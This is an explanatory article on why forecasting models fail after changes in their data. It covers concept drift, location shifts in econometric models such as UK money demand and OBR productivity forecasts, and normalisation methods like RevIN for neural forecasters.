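# Why forecasting models fail when the data change, and how online adaptation responds

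## What a forecasting model assumes about its data

Time series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the demand of recent weeks. Every forecast has a *forecast origin*, the time when it is made using only the data seen so far, and a *horizon* H, the number of steps ahead it reaches. If a utility predicts at midnight the demand for each of the next 24 hours, the origin is midnight and the horizon is 24. Many forecasting models take as input only a *look-back window* of the most recent L observations, such as those from the last 168 hours.

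*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting shared by most work on neural forecasters. The model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes L numbers as input and outputs H numbers. The modeller cuts a fixed stretch of history, the training set, into pairs of a look-back window and the H values that followed it. An optimisation algorithm then searches for the parameters that bring the forecasts closest to those values. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the model is *frozen*. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls this offline learning, in contrast to online learning, where the model keeps changing as new data arrive.

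"Closest" usually refers to the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. One error of 10 then counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation, which is the average over all the outcomes that could follow the given inputs. The econometricians Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, note that this theorem holds in a stationary world and warn that conditional expectations can be badly biased when later outcomes come from a different distribution. Training can only estimate the conditional expectation that held during the training period. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, similarly note that machine learning models in general describe the world as it was when they were fitted.

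### Stationarity and the ways to lack it

A series is *stationary* if, for every k, the joint distribution of k consecutive observations, yₜ₊₁ to yₜ₊ₖ, does not depend on t. The mean, the spread, the correlation between neighbours and the chance of a rare spike must therefore all stay constant. Many methods need only a weaker version, in which the mean is constant, the variance is finite, and the covariance between two observations depends only on the distance between them.

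A stationary series can rise and fall. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of Canadian lynx, whose numbers climb until they outgrow the food supply and then crash. The series counts as stationary because these cycles have no fixed length, so nobody can say in advance whether a given year will fall on a peak or in a trough. Sales that peak every December are not stationary, because their distribution in December differs from that in June.

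A trend moves the mean steadily, and seasonality moves it in a fixed cycle. The variance can change as well. Australian gas production, another of the textbook's series, has a trend and a seasonal pattern, and its swings grow over time. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step, so the level wanders with no tendency to return to a fixed value. The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change. For example, a hot day adds more to electricity demand after households install air conditioning.

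Most of these have standard treatments, but a relation that changes at an unforeseen moment does not. Taking logarithms steadies a growing variance. Subtracting the previous value from each observation (differencing) removes a wandering level. Google's share price wandered during 2015, for example, but its day-to-day changes looked like pure noise. Subtracting the value from the same month of the previous year removes a seasonal pattern. According to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, most statistical forecasting methods assume that transformations of this kind can make a series approximately stationary. Forecasters therefore assume that something about the data is constant, such as the shape of the year or the distribution of the daily changes, but rarely that the raw data are stationary.

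### A nonstationary series that a fixed rule forecasts

A nonstationary series can have a best forecasting rule that never changes, so nonstationarity alone does not make a model fail. The random walk yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ is an example, where the steps εₜ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If it starts from zero, its variance after t steps is tσ², so its distribution changes at every step. The value h steps ahead equals yₜ plus h future steps, each with mean zero, so its conditional expectation is yₜ at every horizon. Forecasting the last observation therefore minimizes expected squared error at every time step.

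This rule can forecast poorly even though it is the best possible. Its expected squared error is hσ², which grows without limit as the horizon h lengthens, whereas Castle and Hendry note that in a stationary series the uncertainty of long-range forecasts never exceeds the variance of the series itself. Even so, the rule never needs revising, because the law that links the next value to the past stays the same. Its forecasts are also not systematically too high or too low.

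A forecasting model fails when it treats the wrong thing as constant. For a random walk with σ = 1, forecasting the next value by the mean of all past values gives an expected squared error of about 34 after 100 steps. Forecasting it by the last observation gives an error of 1. A model with a fixed mean also forecasts a steady trend or a repeating season badly, but a model with the right rule can forecast both well. Specifying the model better in advance cannot prevent the errors that arise when the data stop following the rule it has learned.

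### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let X stand for the inputs of a forecast and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution is a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes what tends to follow it. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and *concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X). When forecasting electricity demand from temperature, an unusually hot summer is a covariate shift, while the spread of air conditioning causes concept drift. A random walk continually undergoes covariate shift because its level moves to values that no earlier look-back window contained, but it never undergoes concept drift.

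Covariate shift would not bias a model that had P(Y | X) right for every possible input, but real models are right, at best, only where they had data. Neural forecasters often start by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, both computed on the training set. Berthelier and colleagues point out that electricity consumption and road traffic tend to grow over the years, so these statistics no longer match the series by the time the model is in use. The network then has to extrapolate. Concept drift is worse because it makes even a previously perfect model inaccurate.

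Papers use the terms for drift differently. Gama and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and distinguish "real" drift, in P(Y | X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X). *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) uses "concept drift" only for change in the conditional distribution and calls covariate shift "temporal shift". Webb and colleagues let one episode of drift be of both kinds, and call it "pure" when only one of the two distributions changes. Their usage suits forecasting, where pure cases are hard to find because the inputs are mostly earlier outcomes. If demand starts to run higher than its past would suggest, P(Y | X) has changed, and P(X) changes too because today's higher demand is part of tomorrow's look-back window.

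Even standard examples can be misclassified. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor recalibration as a typical cause of covariate shift, on the ground that the underlying mechanism stays the same. But suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees higher after recalibration, while demand depends on the true temperature. A reading of 20 now goes with the demand that used to go with 18. P(Y | X) has changed even though the physics has not, because X is the reading, so a frozen model will mispredict demand.

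Whether there is drift depends on what the inputs include. The relation between last week's demand and future demand may differ between January and July, but it may well be constant once the date is also an input. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate a shift in the conditional distribution with a plot of an electricity customer for whom similar look-back windows came before quite different horizons. It is impossible to tell from the plot alone whether the relation changed or the window lacked relevant information, such as a holiday. Zhao and colleagues stress the second possibility, that the look-back window often does not hold enough information to determine what comes next.

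### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

An artificial series, the *step example*, illustrates these differences. It consists of independent noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for the first 100 steps and 3 from step 101 on. Each stretch is a *regime*, a period during which the process generating the data stays the same, and the point where one regime changes to the next is a *changepoint*. P(Y | X) changes immediately at the changepoint, because the next value is now centred on 3 whatever the look-back window contains. P(X) changes over the following steps, as the new values enter the window.

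The change in the step example is abrupt. Webb and colleagues define abrupt drift as a transition between two stable periods that takes no longer than some limit, which the analyst has to choose for the domain. They count a market crash as abrupt but not a recession. The same event can therefore be abrupt in monthly data and drawn out in hourly data.

Gradual change comes in two forms. In the first, the mean climbs steadily, for example from 0 to 3 in 30 steps of 0.1. In the second, a regime with mean 0 alternates with a new one with mean 3, which supplies a growing share of the observations. Webb and colleagues give the example of technicians who test a replacement for a failing sensor by switching back and forth between the two. Gama and colleagues call the first form "incremental" and reserve "gradual" for the second. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction,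 between one generating mechanism whose parameters change gradually and two mechanisms that coexist for a time. Halfway through, both forms have a mean of 1.5, and so the same best forecast under squared error. But in the first, the observations cluster around 1.5 with a variance of 1, while in the second they cluster around 0 and 3, with a variance of 3.25 and comparatively few values near the forecast.

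A change is recurring when an earlier regime comes back, as when a person uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. Data from the earlier regime then become useful again. If the return follows the calendar, a model with the date as input can learn it like any other seasonal pattern.

Real series rarely change in only one way. *Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust*, a 2025 paper on online forecasting, gives the example of electricity consumption, which rises slowly from year to year with population and the economy but also shifts suddenly within a year because of price changes and holidays. The paper concludes that the usual categories of change, which come from work on classification, fit time series poorly.

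### One unusual observation

Suppose the value at step 101 is 3.2. It may be the first observation of a new regime, or it may be an *outlier*, a single anomalous value in a series whose law has not changed. If it is an outlier, Gama and colleagues say, the model should stay as it is. In two worked examples by Castle and Hendry, ignoring a one-off outlier made the next forecast slightly worse, while ignoring a lasting shift in the mean made it much worse.

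At the moment of the unusual value, no test can separate the two. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, showed why. They considered four things that an unusual event might do to a series:

- affect a single observation;
- move the level for good;
- move the level by an amount that then fades by a constant factor at each step;
- act as one large random shock, which then spreads through the series by its ordinary dynamics.

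For each of the four types of event, they estimated the size of the effect by least squares from the residuals (the differences between the observations and the model's one-step forecasts). If the event falls on the last observation, all four estimates equal that observation's residual, so the types can't be distinguished without later observations.

In the step example, a few of them are enough. The old regime produces a value more than 3 away from its mean about once in 370 steps, so 100 steps with no change have roughly a 24% chance of including at least one such value. Under the old regime, the probability that two successive values average 3 or more is about 1 in 90,000. The change can also be hard to notice at first, because the new regime's first value is below 2 about one time in six.

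Many methods for finding changepoints do not wait for such confirmation. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, proved that only a bounded loss function, which limits how much any single observation can count, protects against arbitrarily extreme outliers. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) compares the standard Bayesian method with a robust variant on 600 simulated observations, with lasting changes at steps 200 and 400 and single corrupted values at steps 100, 300 and 500. The standard method marked the corrupted values as changepoints, while the robust variant marked only the lasting changes. Isolated outliers far from any real change are easier to handle than what Webb and colleagues call a blip, a genuine but very short regime such as an online shop's hourly sales on Cyber Monday. A model that adapts to the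 blip has to readjust the next day.

### The mean of all the data after a step

The simplest forecaster for the step example is the mean of every observation so far. Few forecasters do better while the mean of the series stays constant. At step 100, its expected squared error for the next value is 1.01, of which 1 comes from unpredictable noise and 0.01 from estimating the mean with 100 observations.

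After the changepoint, the record contains 100 observations centred on 0 and n centred on 3. Their mean has expected value 3n/(100 + n), which is 300/(100 + n) below 3.

| Observations of the new regime (n) | Expected mean of all data | Shortfall from 3 | Expected squared error of the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 8.4 |
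| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.3 |
| 900 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

A frozen model, with its mean fixed at step 100, would stay in the top row permanently. The full-history mean recovers, but very slowly, and in the meantime its errors do not cancel out, because almost every forecast is still too low after ten observations of the new regime.

The mean recovers more slowly when the old record is longer. With m observations before the changepoint instead of 100, the shortfall after n new observations is 3m/(m + n), so halving it takes m new observations. If the old regime lasted 1,000 steps, the shortfall would still be about 2.7 after 100 new observations. Old observations make the mean more precise as long as the distribution stays constant, but they slow its recovery after a change. Discarding them speeds up recovery but makes the estimate noisier because it uses fewer observations.

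## Why a shift in level makes a fitted model fail

The mean of all past observations is a crude forecaster, but most econometric models share its weakness. They estimate a level to which the data return, and their forecasts keep returning to that estimate after the true level has moved. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have built a theory of forecasting around this weakness since the 1990s. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) defines *forecast failure* as forecasts being significantly less accurate than one would expect from the model's fit to past data or from its earlier record. Forecasts of a very volatile series can therefore be poor all the time without failing in this sense, as long as they are no worse than expected.

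### Six sources of error

*Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) splits the error of a one-step forecast into six parts that sum to it exactly. The split compares the best possible prediction from all relevant information, the best possible prediction from the information the modeller has, and the fitted model's prediction.

| Source of error | What it consists of | What it does to the errors |
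|---|---|---|
| Future shock | The part of the outcome that no information could predict | Adds variance only |
| Missing information | The gap between the best prediction from everything relevant and the best from the modeller's data | Adds variance only |
| Change after the origin | The gap between the law that generates the outcome and the law at the forecast origin | Gives errors of one sign if the mean moves |
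| Wrong model | The gap between the law at the origin and the model, before any estimation error | Adds variance only, if the data are stationary and the model has the right mean and trend |
| Mismeasured latest data | The effect of errors in the inputs at the origin | Resembles a change in the mean until a revision removes it |
| Estimated parameters | The effect of using estimates from a finite sample | Mostly adds variance, which shrinks as the sample grows |

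A wrong model need not fail. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show why with an outcome y that has mean θ and depends on inputs such as z, whose mean is κ:

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

If a modeller overlooks z and forecasts y by its mean, the forecast error is β(z − κ) + ε. When the data are stationary, this error averages zero, and its typical size is the same after the forecast origin as in the training data. The forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but no worse than the model's past fit implies. The exceptions are models that omit an intercept or trend present in the data.

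Suppose that the modeller has the exact equation and one parameter changes. If β becomes β\*, the error gains the term (β\* − β)(z − κ), which averages zero. If θ becomes θ\*, the error gains θ\* − θ, which has the same sign in every period until someone revises the estimate. A *location shift* is an abrupt change of this kind in a mean, whether of one series or of a relation between several. Clements and Hendry simulated a system of two variables. When they changed all its intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 error standard deviations but held the long-run means fixed, the plotted series looked almost the same as before. Moving the long-run means by only three standard deviations produced an obvious break.

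However, a change in β is harmless only on average over z. If hot days start to add more to electricity demand, the forecast errors may cancel out over a whole year, but the forecasts will all be too low during a heatwave, when the utility still has to meet demand.

### Forecasts that return to the wrong place

Hendry's analysis centres on the *equilibrium-correction model*. Money holdings, prices and spending each wander over time, but a suitable combination of them tends to return to a fixed mean. (Econometricians call such series cointegrated.) The model forecasts the next change as average growth plus a correction that closes part of the current gap between the combination and that mean. With a single variable x and no growth, the process is

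xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = α(xₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

where μ is the equilibrium mean and α lies between −1 and 0. If α is −0.1 and x stands 0.2 above μ, the expected change is −0.02. Independent noise around a fixed mean, as in the step example, is the case α = −1, where the whole gap closes at once. According to Clements and Hendry, the wider class includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (systems that predict several series from their joint past) and many models of financial volatility.

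Suppose that μ changes to μ\* just after the forecast origin T, while the model still contains μ. The forecast is x_T + α(x_T − μ), and the outcome is x_T + α(x_T − μ\*) plus noise. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives an average error of

−α(μ\* − μ)

The average error does not depend on the current value x_T, so it is the same from every later forecast origin, however far the data have moved towards the new mean.

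For longer horizons, a fraction (1 + α)ʰ of any gap is left after h steps. The model therefore forecasts μ + (1 + α)ʰ(x_T − μ), while the outcome averages μ\* + (1 + α)ʰ(x_T − μ\*). The average error in the level is

[1 − (1 + α)ʰ](μ\* − μ)

which grows with the horizon until it equals the whole shift.

Hendry illustrates this with numbers that roughly fit UK money holdings in the 1980s, measured in logarithms relative to spending and adjusted for the interest that holders forgo. The adjustment coefficient α is −0.1, the equilibrium mean rises by 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.015. The one-step bias is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than three standard deviations of the noise. For forecasts of the level, the bias grows to 0.17 at four quarters ahead and 0.33 at ten, and it approaches 0.5, or 33 standard deviations, at longer horizons. For forecasts of the quarterly change, the bias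 falls from 0.05 for the next quarter to 0.02 for the tenth, because the shift does not affect long-run growth.

The forecasts can point in the opposite direction to the data. Once money has settled at its new level, its average change is zero. But it is still 0.5 too high by the old equation, so the model forecasts a fall of 0.05 for the next quarter. The fall does not happen, and the model forecasts it again the next quarter. Clements and Hendry dropped the older name "error-correction" models because, after a shift, these models correct towards an equilibrium that no longer exists, and the errors persist.

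### Repeating the last change, and what it costs

A much simpler rule ignores the equilibrium and forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. In Hendry's illustration, money rises by 0.05 on average in the first quarter after the shift and by 0.045 in the second. The rule forecasts 0.05 for the second quarter, so it is off by 0.005, about 0.3 standard deviations. The table below shows average changes in percent, without noise, for money that starts at its old equilibrium. The last column is for a differenced version of the old model, which forecasts 0.9 times the last change.

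| Quarter after the shift | Actual change | Old model | Repeat the last change | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −0.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | −3.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.1 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The simple rule's forecast uses the last change, which contains last quarter's random shock. That shock will not recur, so the forecast error includes two shocks instead of one and its variance roughly doubles. Even so, after a shift of 0.5, Hendry puts the old model's mean squared error at about six times that of the rule, or about 5.5 times if we include a covariance that the calculation leaves out. The rule is more accurate only if the old model's one-step bias exceeds about one standard deviation of the noise, which here means a shift in the equilibrium of at least 0.15 or so. When nothing has shifted, the rule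 roughly doubles the error variance without reducing any bias.

Differencing the fitted model keeps more of what the modeller knows. Hendry estimates the equation, then subtracts its form for one period from its form for the next. The equilibrium mean appears in both and cancels, so the forecast change is (1 + α) times the last one. From the second quarter after the shift, the forecast has zero bias, and its error variance is exactly twice that of the noise, slightly less than that from repeating the last change.

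Forecasters at finance ministries and central banks have long used another repair, *intercept correction*, in which they add the model's latest error to its next forecast. Castle and colleagues show that the two repairs give the same one-step forecasts. The old model's forecast change is α(x_T − μ), and its latest error was (x_T − x_{T−1}) − α(x_{T−1} − μ). Adding them cancels μ and leaves (1 + α)(x_T − x_{T−1}), which is also the other repair's forecast change. In the step example, the frozen mean of 0 plus the latest error is the latest observation. Forecasting with the latest observation has an expected squared error of 2, compared with 1.01 for the mean before the change and 10 for the frozen mean after it.

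At longer horizons the noise in the correction builds up. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested corrections on a model of UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data up to 1979 and forecast 1980 to 1993, after a recession and a change of government policy had probably altered the long-run relation. Its forecasts of earnings three years ahead were 8.9% too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 3.7%. Adding the latest error at every step cut the average error to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation to 12.2%, so the total error was larger. Adding the average of the last four errors instead gave 4.1% and 8.0%, slightly better overall than no correction. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, develop the same idea by replacing the old equilibrium with a local average,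 which raises the problem of window choice, or how many recent observations to include.

### Shifts before and after the forecast origin

None of these repairs helps with a shift that has not yet happened. In the first row of the table, every method is wrong by 5% because each forecasts from data that predate the shift. Hendry stresses that the simple rules then have the same bias as the equilibrium-correction model, and more variance. The simple rules gain their advantage one period later. In terms of the six sources, a shift after the forecast origin counts as a change in the law, which nobody can remedy. Once the origin has moved past the shift, the model is wrong for the current law, and the choice of method matters.

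How often a forecaster issues new forecasts therefore affects which method looks best. Clements and Hendry (2008) report a study in which three economists compared the model of Norway's central bank with other methods. Over a single evaluation of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and a rule that repeats the last change did worst. When the economists split the same 12 quarters into three shorter runs, that rule did best, because more of the forecasts started after a shift. The frequency of the data matters too. If shifts arrive once in several years, differencing adds variance to many more forecasts per shift with daily data than with quarterly data, so Hendry doubts that it is as worthwhile with daily data.

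### UK money demand after 1984

The numbers in Hendry's illustration come from the real failure of an equation for UK M1, the money in cash and current accounts. The equation had held steady for almost a decade, using the market interest rate as the cost of holding money. In 1984 a Banking Act legalised interest on chequing accounts, so the true cost fell to the difference between the market rate and the rate banks paid. Hendry compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts of real money growth for the 20 quarters from mid-1984. The table gives their average error and root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE, in the units of the data).

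| Method | Average error (%) | Root mean squared error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, market rate only | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Repeat the last change | under 0.001 | 2.25 |
| Average of the last four changes | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Model with the corrected interest cost | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Corrected model, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The old model had fitted the past with a standard error of 1.3%. After the Act, it forecast a large fall in money during the largest sustained rise on record. Its average error of 4.4% is close to the theoretical 5%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Hendry took the size of the shift from this episode.

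Differencing the old model cut its root mean squared error from 4.9% to 1.8% without using any knowledge of the Act. Differencing the corrected model, which did not need it, raised the error from 1.14% to 1.79%, a small increase compared with the old model's 4.9% error. The corrected model's 1.14% was also lower because these equations use the interest rate and inflation of the quarter they forecast. When Hendry forecast those variables as well, the corrected model's error rose to 1.59%, not far below the 1.8% of the differenced old model.

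### Official forecasts of UK productivity

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the UK government's official forecasts, provides an example of a shift in a series' growth rate rather than its level. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), output per hour grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.5% a year in the decade after. A forecaster who keeps the old rate overstates output per hour by about 1.7% after one year and 8.5% after five.

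The OBR made five-year productivity forecasts twice a year, and each rose towards the old trend while actual productivity stayed nearly flat. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry compare these forecasts with a smoothed version of the repairs above. The root mean squared error was 3.63 for the OBR and 1.21 for the smoothed version, on an index where productivity in early 2009 equals 100.

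Castle and Hendry helped to design the winning rule, so its performance after they published it is an important check. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, extends the comparison to 2025, using only data available at each date. Before the pandemic the rule, which averages over the previous two years, was substantially better from about five quarters ahead. Over the whole period the two performed similarly up to about ten quarters ahead. Beyond that, at the horizons that matter for budget rules, the rule's advantage grew steadily with the horizon.

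The OBR later moved away from the old trend. The Resolution Foundation reports that it justified its later medium-term assumption as roughly halfway between the growth rates before and after the crisis. That is close to the full-history mean when both regimes are equally long, and like that mean, it keeps growth forecasts about 0.85 points a year too high if the slow regime lasts. Other forecasters were also too optimistic, according to the broadcaster WDEZ. The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* reported that the OBR lowered its expected productivity growth by 0.3 points in November 2025. Its new forecast still rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

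The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes much of the error in its forecasts for 2024–25 to the pandemic and the energy price shock of 2022, which nobody could have put into a forecast beforehand, and acknowledges that better modelling could have avoided some of the rest. This is a fair defence for shifts that happen after the forecast origin, but it does not apply to productivity forecasts that erred in the same direction for over a decade.

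### Does the causally correct model forecast best?

According to Clements and Hendry, a model with the right causal variables forecasts better than a rule with none if the model matches the process that generates the data, or if that process is stationary. Otherwise, the rule can forecast better. *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) gives an example in which national output depends only on the exchange rate at first, and later only on the interest rate. Last period's output has no causal effect in either regime. Yet after the switch, if it goes unnoticed, forecasting that output will be the same as last period can have less bias than using a model built on the exchange rate.

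Hendry explains why a rule with no causal content can forecast well. The last observed change reflects every cause now operating in the economy, at its current strength, including causes that no economist has identified. The rule captures all these effects one period late, without estimating anything. It can forecast better than a causal model even when nothing shifts, if the model omits something important that changes slowly.

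Causal knowledge can still help with forecasting. In the money example, the corrected model was the most accurate, and the differenced old model beat the rule that repeats the last change. Results for UK output between 2008 and 2011 were similar. Castle and colleagues forecast annual growth one quarter ahead with a vector autoregression in output, inflation and interest rates, which had a root mean squared error of 2.0 percentage points. The differenced version, with the same estimated coefficients, had an error of 1.1, compared with 1.6 for repeating the latest growth rate.

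The same study found the opposite for forecasts of unemployment from 2009 to 2014, based on past unemployment and the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. That relation had not shifted, and intercept correction raised the basic model's root mean squared error from 0.90 to 1.10 points. There were only six annual forecasts, so the ranking is fragile. The robust methods were more accurate in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift.

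### Wrong forecasts, right policy advice

Hendry and Mizon argue that a model that forecasts badly after a shift may still be useful for judging policies, because the two uses depend on different parts of the model. A policy question concerns the difference between the outcomes with and without a measure. A location shift adds the same error to both forecasts, so the error cancels in the difference. In the old money equation, an interest rate one point higher lowers long-run money holdings by about 7%. The 1984 shift made forecasts of the level too low, by an amount that approached half the money stock at long horizons, but on its own it did not change that 7% effect. The rule that repeats the last change cannot be used to compare policies, because it forecasts the same path whatever the government does.

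The reply has conditions. Hendry and Mizon say that a policy model is invalid if it has the causes wrong, if the link between instrument and target depends on something else that changes, or if the policy itself changes the model's parameters. The money case comes close to failing in the second way. If banks had raised the rate on deposits whenever the market rate rose, the cost of holding money would have risen by less, and the 7% would have been too large. Hendry found that a constant rate of 7.2% from mid-1985 tracked the deposit rate closely, which suggests that the effect still held. A policy model that is somewhat wrong can still be useful, because its estimated effect is closer to the truth than an assumed effect of zero if it has the right sign and is less than double the true size.

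Hendry and Mizon therefore propose using a robust rule for the baseline forecast and adding the econometric model's estimate of the policy effect. The rule adjusts for the shift that has already happened, and the model supplies the effect of the newly announced measure, which the rule alone would miss because it is a break after the forecast origin.

Castle and Hendry use failed forecasts as counterfactuals. UK unemployment rose far less in 2020 than their econometric model implied, and they interpret the gap as the jobs saved by the government's furlough scheme. This assumes that the relation in their model would have held without the scheme. But unemployment had been surprisingly low once before without any furlough. Output fell by 6% in 2008–09 and unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, whereas a 2% fall in output in the early 1990s had taken it from 7% to 10%.

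## How neural forecasters behave after a change

Unlike the equation for UK money demand, neural forecasters have no equilibrium mean written into them, but training can give them the same weakness. A linear forecaster, the simplest case, computes each of its H outputs as a weighted sum of the L values in the look-back window, plus a constant. If every input rises by Δ, each output rises by Δ times the sum of its weights. *GatedLinear* (2026) points out that a shift in level passes correctly into the forecast only if the weights sum to exactly one. If they sum to 0.9, a shift of 3 leaves a bias of 0.3, and a shift of 30 leaves one of 3.

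Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. In the old regime of the step example, past values do not help predict the next one, so the best weights and constant are all zero. After the change, the forecast stays at 0 no matter how many values near 3 enter the window.

A deeper network replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear function. Training constrains this function only near the windows in the training set. Elsewhere its values depend on the architecture and on where the optimisation stopped, so the forecast for a window at a level outside the training range can be almost arbitrary. Under concept drift, a window may look just like those in the training set, and the network then gives the forecast that would have been right before the change.

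Transformers, the networks behind most recent forecasters, use *attention*, which computes from each input window how much weight to give its different parts. The weights therefore change with the data even when the parameters are frozen, but the rule for computing them stays fixed. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that conditioning on the window in this way does not by itself specify how the underlying process changes.

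### How much accuracy frozen forecasters lose

Test errors usually exceed training errors even when the data don't change, because a network partly fits the noise in its training data. An error that keeps growing as the training data age is a clearer sign of drift. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) looked for this in forecasts of 16 series, the processor and memory use of eight machines. Processor forecasts got gradually worse on five of the machines, but the error across all 16 series mostly stayed about level.

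Another approach is to measure how much adapting the model during the test period reduces the error. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, using six forecasters on the ETT benchmarks, which record the load and temperature of electricity transformers. On the hourly series ETTh1, adaptation lowered the MSE by 1–2% for forecasts 96 steps ahead and by 3–10% for forecasts 720 steps ahead. Some of that gain may come from correcting flaws the models had from the start, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much error the change in the data caused.

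Severe shifts can also do little harm. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) preregistered predictions about frozen forecasters, and several failed. One was that STAEformer, a transformer for traffic data, would drop at least two places in the ranking under one kind of shift, but the model ranked first on every dataset evaluated. Chronos-2, a model pretrained on many series, did not degrade in most settings. Both frozen models tested degraded in only one setting, San Diego traffic data, where adding an adaptation module raised the mean absolute error from 26.1 to 27.8.

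Architecture matters too. *TStruct* (2026) trained three versions of a network on the earliest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of ETTh1's training data, or on all of it, and tested them all on the same period. The version with attention was always less accurate than the one with a linear layer. The paper attributes this to attention's sensitivity to training data from a limited period. But attention was also less accurate with all the training data, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the data's age.

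### Reversible instance normalisation

Kim et al. (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, normalise each window by its own statistics instead of those of the training set. The method, RevIN for short, first computes the window's mean and variance:

μₓ = (x₁ + … + x_L)/L  and  σₓ² = Σ(xᵢ − μₓ)²/(L − 1)

It then normalises the window, applies the network f, and undoes the normalisation:

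x̃ = (x − μₓ)/σₓ  and  ŷ = σₓ f(x̃) + μₓ

If the whole series moves up by 3, RevIN's normalized input x̃ stays the same and the forecast moves up by 3. For a linear forecaster, RevIN has the same effect as forcing the weights to sum to one.

The original method also multiplies x̃ by a learned number α and adds another, β, then reverses both steps on the network's output. Berthelier and colleagues found that, compared with no normalisation, RevIN reduced test error by an average of 70.63% with these parameters and 70.62% without them.

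In the step example, suppose someone trains a forecaster with RevIN and a 96-step window on a long record of the old regime. The normalised windows contain only noise, so the network's best output is zero and the forecast is the window mean. After the change, the window mean moves only as fast as new observations replace old ones. Its expected value n steps after the change is 3n/96, which is about 0.31 after ten steps and reaches 3 after 96.

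The table compares the expected squared error of the next forecast for three rules: the frozen mean of 0, the window mean, and the last value.

| Observations of the new regime | Window mean | Error, frozen mean | Error, window mean | Error, last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 1.50 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
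| 96 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

RevIN thus corrects for the change completely, but only once the whole window lies in the new regime. Until then, it normalises observations from both regimes with a single mean. Ten steps after the change, the window's standard deviation has risen from 1 to about 1.36. In normalised units, the old observations centre on −0.23 and the new ones on 1.98. The jump is still visible in x̃, but training on constant-mean noise does not teach a network to use it. A network whose training data contained many such jumps could learn to forecast the new level.

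*Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) addresses shifts inside a window by giving each time step its own offset and scale. This suits differences that recur at the same position in every window. An unforeseen jump is harder to handle because its position in the window moves back by one each time the window advances a step.

### Subtracting the last value

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) proposed a simpler method, NLinear, which subtracts the last value in the window from every input, applies a linear layer and adds the value back. If the layer outputs zero, the forecast is the last value. In the step example, this forecast follows the jump after one observation, but it adds that observation's noise to all H forecasts. If the last value were an outlier of 3.2 in the old regime, it would raise the whole forecast path by 3.2 but the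 96-step mean by only 0.03.

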